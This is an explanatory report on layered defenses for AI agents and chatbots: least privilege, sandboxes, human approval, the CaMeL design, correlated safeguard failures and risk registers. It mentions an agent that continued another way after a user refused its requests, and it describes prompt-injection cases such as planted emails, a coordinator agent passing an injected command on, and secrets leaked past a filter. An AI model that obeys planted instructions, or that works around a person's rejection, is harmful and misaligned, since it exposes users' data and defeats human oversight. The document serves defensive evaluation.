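Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. An assistant that only summarizes email needs permission to read messages, but not to send or delete them. Software can enforce such limits by checking every action against written rules. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports that one such system, Progent, cut attack success from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo, which tests agents against planted instructions. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 79.4 to 76.3 percent.

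The external monitor in *Kairos* cut attack success from 47.0 to 2.7 percent without reducing the number of ordinary tasks completed. It was also effective on a separate test with open-ended tasks, but there agents under attack finished 37.1 percent of their users' tasks with the monitor and 55.5 percent without it. A buyer who looked only at performance when there were no attacks would have missed this drop.

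A sandbox keeps an agent's programs away from outside files and networks. Singh and Srinivasa tested one with a coding agent. None of their attacks caused harm, but in the larger of two experiments the agent failed 12 of 24 harmless runs because it couldn't upload a report. They then allowed software outside the sandbox to deliver requests to an approved service. The uploads worked again, and so did attacks that added a secret to a report going to the same service. A filter for lines containing known secrets helped, but it missed two attacks that sent a secret value without the label that normally came before it.

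An email assistant with a list of approved addresses has the same weakness. A message to the accountant can pass the address check even if another client's payslips are attached, so the rules have to cover the contents as well as the destination.

Companies often rely on human approval for actions that rules cannot judge. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 113 people without a software background, who supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected each action, another left the decisions to a model, and a third wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

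The people writing rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. In this group, 148 of the excess actions went ahead, about 60 percent of the total, and the participants had personally approved 133 of them. People who judged every action separately blocked about 20 percentage points more but still let through roughly four in ten.

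These tasks were simulated, but reports from real users show a similar pattern. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that failures of user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In others, the approval prompt gave too little information to judge the action. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking command to run a script authorizes whatever the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that an action can be harmless alone but harmful as the last step of a sequence, so a person may need information that the action itself doesn't contain.

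Attackers could exploit this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. Rejecting an action may not stop the agent. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, and the agent then continued another way.

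Human approval should count only for the share of bad actions that people reject in tests. It will probably work best when the agent asks for approval rarely, for actions that can't be undone, and shows the actual recipient and attachment. A rejection should also block every other way of getting the same result.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design, prevents an email from adding steps to an agent's plan. It uses two language models (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). A planning model receives the user's request but not the untrusted material, and writes a program that lists the steps. A second model processes the untrusted material but has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026) and other projects extend this design.

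In the earlier tax-return example, the user asked on Tuesday for a summary of unread messages. The planning model would write a program that fetches the messages, has the second model summarize them and shows the result. The thief's email could distort the summary but could not make the program send a file, because the program has no step for sending one.

Monday's request, to send the tax return to the accountant, is harder because the program has to send something. If it looks for the accountant's address in recent messages, a planted email could supply a false one. CaMeL therefore records where each piece of data came from, and its owner can set a policy that files may go only to addresses the user supplied.

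CaMeL's security depends heavily on these policies. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its policy checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. Two other attacks succeeded without the checks because the user had told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. Separating plans from data can't help much when the user asks the agent to follow instructions in the data.

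Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task completion vary widely. Singh and Srinivasa quote the original result, in which CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks and an undefended agent completed 84 percent. When *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted the released software for its own comparison, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

The choice of model explains some of the variation. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 53.8 percent of a set of office tasks, including email, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 81.4 percent with o4-mini at a high reasoning setting. On travel tasks, the figures were 1.4 and 74.3 percent.

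Peters-Gill and colleagues tested newer models on industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because CaMeL has to plan before seeing the data. It is poorly suited to requests such as "deal with anything urgent in my inbox", because nobody can list the steps in advance. The added cost is a smaller obstacle. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the additional model calls for 17 desktop tasks cost $5.40, or about 32 cents per task.

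CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents give each other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages, with each running CaMeL separately. The coordinator copied text from the database into its instructions to the third agent. That agent treated a command planted in the text as a trusted request and emailed private data to an outsider. Passing the text through a separate channel for untrusted data prevented this. In a larger test, the average attack success rate was 12.9 percent without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent ran it separately and zero with the separate channel.

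Even without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in that test. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may only reflect the attacks in the benchmark, and that adaptive ones might succeed. No attacks succeeded with CaMeL either, but that result deserves more credit because it follows from the structure of the system. It should hold for attacks with new wording too, provided CaMeL's software tracks the data correctly. That software is known to miss some indirect ways in which untrusted data can influence a value.

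### A calculation with three layers

Suppose, as an illustration, that safety training stops 90 percent of attacks on a chatbot and a classifier stops 95 percent. Monitoring then stops 80 percent of whatever gets past both. If the training and the classifier fail independently, the share of attacks that get through all three layers is

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001

or 0.1 percent. Now suppose that every attack that beats the classifier also beats the training. The training then stops nothing that the classifier misses, and the share is

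0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01

or 1 percent, exactly what it would be without the training. The risk is ten times higher than in the first calculation, although each layer's own success rate is the same. The table follows 10,000 attacks through the system, with an intermediate case added.

| Attacks that beat the classifier and also beat the training | Missed by the classifier | Of those, stopped by training | Left for monitoring | Get through everything |
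|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent failures) | 500 | 450 | 50 | 10 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 250 | 50 |
| 100% (complete overlap) | 500 | 0 | 500 | 100 |

Training gets credit only for attacks that it stops and the other layers miss. Its overall success rate of 90 percent affects the last three columns only through the overlap. The 80 percent for monitoring must also be measured on attacks that have already got past the other two layers. A monitor that mostly reacts to refusals might stop far fewer of those.

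Overlap does not have to be complete to matter. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two layers that face the same input:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and ρ is the correlation between the failures. With failure rates of 10 and 5 percent, a correlation of only 0.3 raises the chance that both fail from 0.5 to about 2.5 percent. After monitoring, about 0.5 percent of attacks get through, as in the middle row of the table.

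### Measurements of the overlap

Sharma and colleagues came close to measuring what training adds to classifiers. They ran a random tenth of the prompts from their bounty program against different versions of the system. About 16 percent succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14 percent against the trained model. Adding the classifier that reads prompts lowered the figure to 2 percent, and adding the one that reads replies lowered it to 0.5 percent.

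The missing version has classifiers and no safety training, but the published figures limit what its result could have been. If training never helps an attack succeed, it stopped at most the 2 percentage points of attacks that separate 16 from 14 percent, so a system with classifiers alone would have let through between 0.5 and 2.5 percent. Training may therefore have cut the final rate as much as fivefold, from 2.5 to 0.5 percent, or not at all.

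The prompts came from people attacking a system that had both layers, which makes the test realistic but selective. Many had reworded their questions so heavily that even the untrained model gave no harmful answers. The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models such as Astra resist old jailbreaks much better. A buyer should use this experiment's method but ask for current figures.

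*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured overlap directly for agents. It compared a set of fixed rules with several language-model judges on 560 actions that a safeguard should block, such as dangerous commands.

| Pair of safeguards | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and one model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
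| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the judge missed different actions, so combining them worked almost as well as multiplying their miss rates predicts. The two judges failed on many of the same actions, and using judges from different companies helped little. Yang also improved the rules, reducing their misses by a fifth, but this added nothing to a group of three judges because the judges already caught nearly all the additional actions the new rules caught.

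These results come from prepared actions, with no attacker adapting to the safeguards, and Yang does not claim to have shown that rules and judges fail independently. Even a safeguard that fails independently of the other layers doesn't help if it rarely works, and the rules missed 53 percent of dangerous actions in an area they weren't written for.

Refusal training and a classifier built from a language model both depend on interpreting text, so their failures may overlap as the judges' did. A limit on permissions doesn't depend on what the text means, so it is more likely to catch what training misses. This is an inference, since none of these experiments tested refusal training together with a limit on permissions.

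Cunningham and colleagues also found that combining different mechanisms helps. Their probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores did with each other, and the probe and a classifier together beat either alone. They measured this on recorded jailbreaks. But when Alotaibi and Ahmed let attackers adapt to a simpler probe on an older model, the probe stopped none of them.

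Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked systems combining up to seven safeguards. They used two older models with about 7 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to current products. When they tested six safeguards separately on one model, 47 percent of harmful requests got past all six. When they attacked the six together, 57 percent got through, so a buyer who combined the individual results would have underestimated the risk.

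The failure rate in such calculations also depends on the attacker. The strongest safeguard, a safety classifier, let through 3 percent of one kind of attack and 19 percent of another that used about a thirtieth as many attempts. Every layer also leads to refusals of harmless requests. In one set of harmless requests, the worst single safeguard led to refusals of 39 percent, and all seven together raised that to 83 percent.

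A high block rate can also hide overlap between layers. On the model with stronger refusals, one probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but almost none of those would have succeeded without the probe, because it mostly duplicated the model's own refusals. Testers can detect this overlap only by running the same attacks with each layer switched off in turn.

### Three deployments

The table applies the five questions for any safeguard to three common deployments. The answers concern safety training unless they name another layer.

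| Question | Downloadable model | Hosted chatbot with classifiers | Email agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against whom? | Anyone who can run or rent a copy | Members of the public who can only send prompts | Outsiders who send the user email |
| Can they alter it? | Yes, quickly and cheaply | No, while the weights are safe and the provider sells no fine-tuning | No |
| Does it act every time? | Only in unaltered copies | It affects every reply, but doesn't always produce a refusal | It affects every action, but the agent may still obey a planted instruction |
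| What would measure its strength? | Malicious fine-tuning and direct edits | Adaptive attacks with each layer on and off | Adaptive planted instructions in the buyer's own software |
| Does anyone notice and repair a failure? | No, for copies already downloaded | Yes, if the provider monitors accounts and can update the model | Only if someone reviews what the agent did |

### A downloadable model

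Refusal training should get no credit here against deliberate misuse. It can get a little credit against people who use the model without altering it, such as a customer who asks a dangerous question on impulse.

The layers that still work after release are the ones the developer applies beforehand. The developer can filter dangerous material from the training data, although Siddiqui and colleagues point out that this depends on finding nearly all the material that teaches an ability. The developer can also decline to publish a model that proves too dangerous. A business that runs its own copy can add classifiers and account checks, which protect against misuse of that copy but not of other copies.

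Before release, the developer should have outsiders remove the refusals by several methods and measure what the altered model can do. The developer should repeat the work for each new version, and when a cheaper tampering method appears or new tools make the model more capable. A new test can't recall the weights, but it can warn the people who have to defend against them. A suitable entry in a risk register would be:

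> Anyone can remove this model's refusals, so the risk rating is based on the abilities testers measured with the refusals removed, and refusal training does not lower it.

### A hosted chatbot with classifiers

Training deserves substantial credit against casual misuse of a hosted chatbot. Against determined users, it should get only as much credit as tests of how far its failures overlap with those of the other layers support. For dangerous subjects, the chatbot also needs classifiers on prompts and replies, account monitoring with bans, identity checks for users who want less restricted access, and protection of the model weights.

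Suppose testers find 400 attacks that work on a version with classifiers but no refusal training. They run the same attacks on the full system, and refusal training stops 120 of them. That is 30 percent of the attacks the classifiers missed, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so a cautious assessor would credit training with stopping 25 percent. Even if training stopped 90 percent of attacks when tested alone, the assessor should not use that figure for attacks that get past the classifiers.

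The testers should design their attacks to beat the full system, because attacks aimed only at the classifiers would flatter the training. The buyer should also ask how many harmless requests the full system refuses, how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak, and how quickly the provider responds to one. A change to the model or the classifiers should trigger a new test, and so should a newly published jailbreak or a new fine-tuning service. A change in data retention should prompt a review of the credit given to monitoring. Using the illustrative figure, the entry might read:

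> Refusal training deters casual misuse and stops at least 25 percent of tested attacks that get past the classifiers. This claim is valid only until the refusal training or the classifiers change.

### An email agent

An accounting firm might use an assistant that reads clients' messages and sends them documents. The assistant's training can get partial credit for resisting planted instructions, but no credit as the only barrier protecting the clients' files.

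The firm should give the assistant access only to the current client's files, and have software block any address the client has not confirmed. An employee should approve new addresses after seeing the full address and the attachment. For routine jobs with predictable steps, such as sending a monthly statement, a design like CaMeL would add protection with modest drawbacks. For open-ended requests, the firm may have to limit the assistant to preparing drafts for an employee to send.

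Suppose 1,000 planted instructions reach the assistant in a year, and it obeys 0.5 percent of them. With training alone, the firm could expect five incidents a year. If four of them would have sent a file to an unknown address, the address check stops those four. The fifth might send the wrong document to a real client, which only a check on the contents or a careful employee could catch.

The firm should test adaptive attacks in its own software and allow repeated attempts. It should record how many ordinary tasks the assistant still completes, and include some bad requests among those that employees review, to find out how many they approve. It should test again when it changes the model or gives the assistant a new tool, a new kind of file or another agent to work with. Its risk register could then say:

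Software limits prevent client files from being sent to unconfirmed addresses. A planted email could still cause the model to send a file to the wrong confirmed address, and training reduces that risk but does not remove it.
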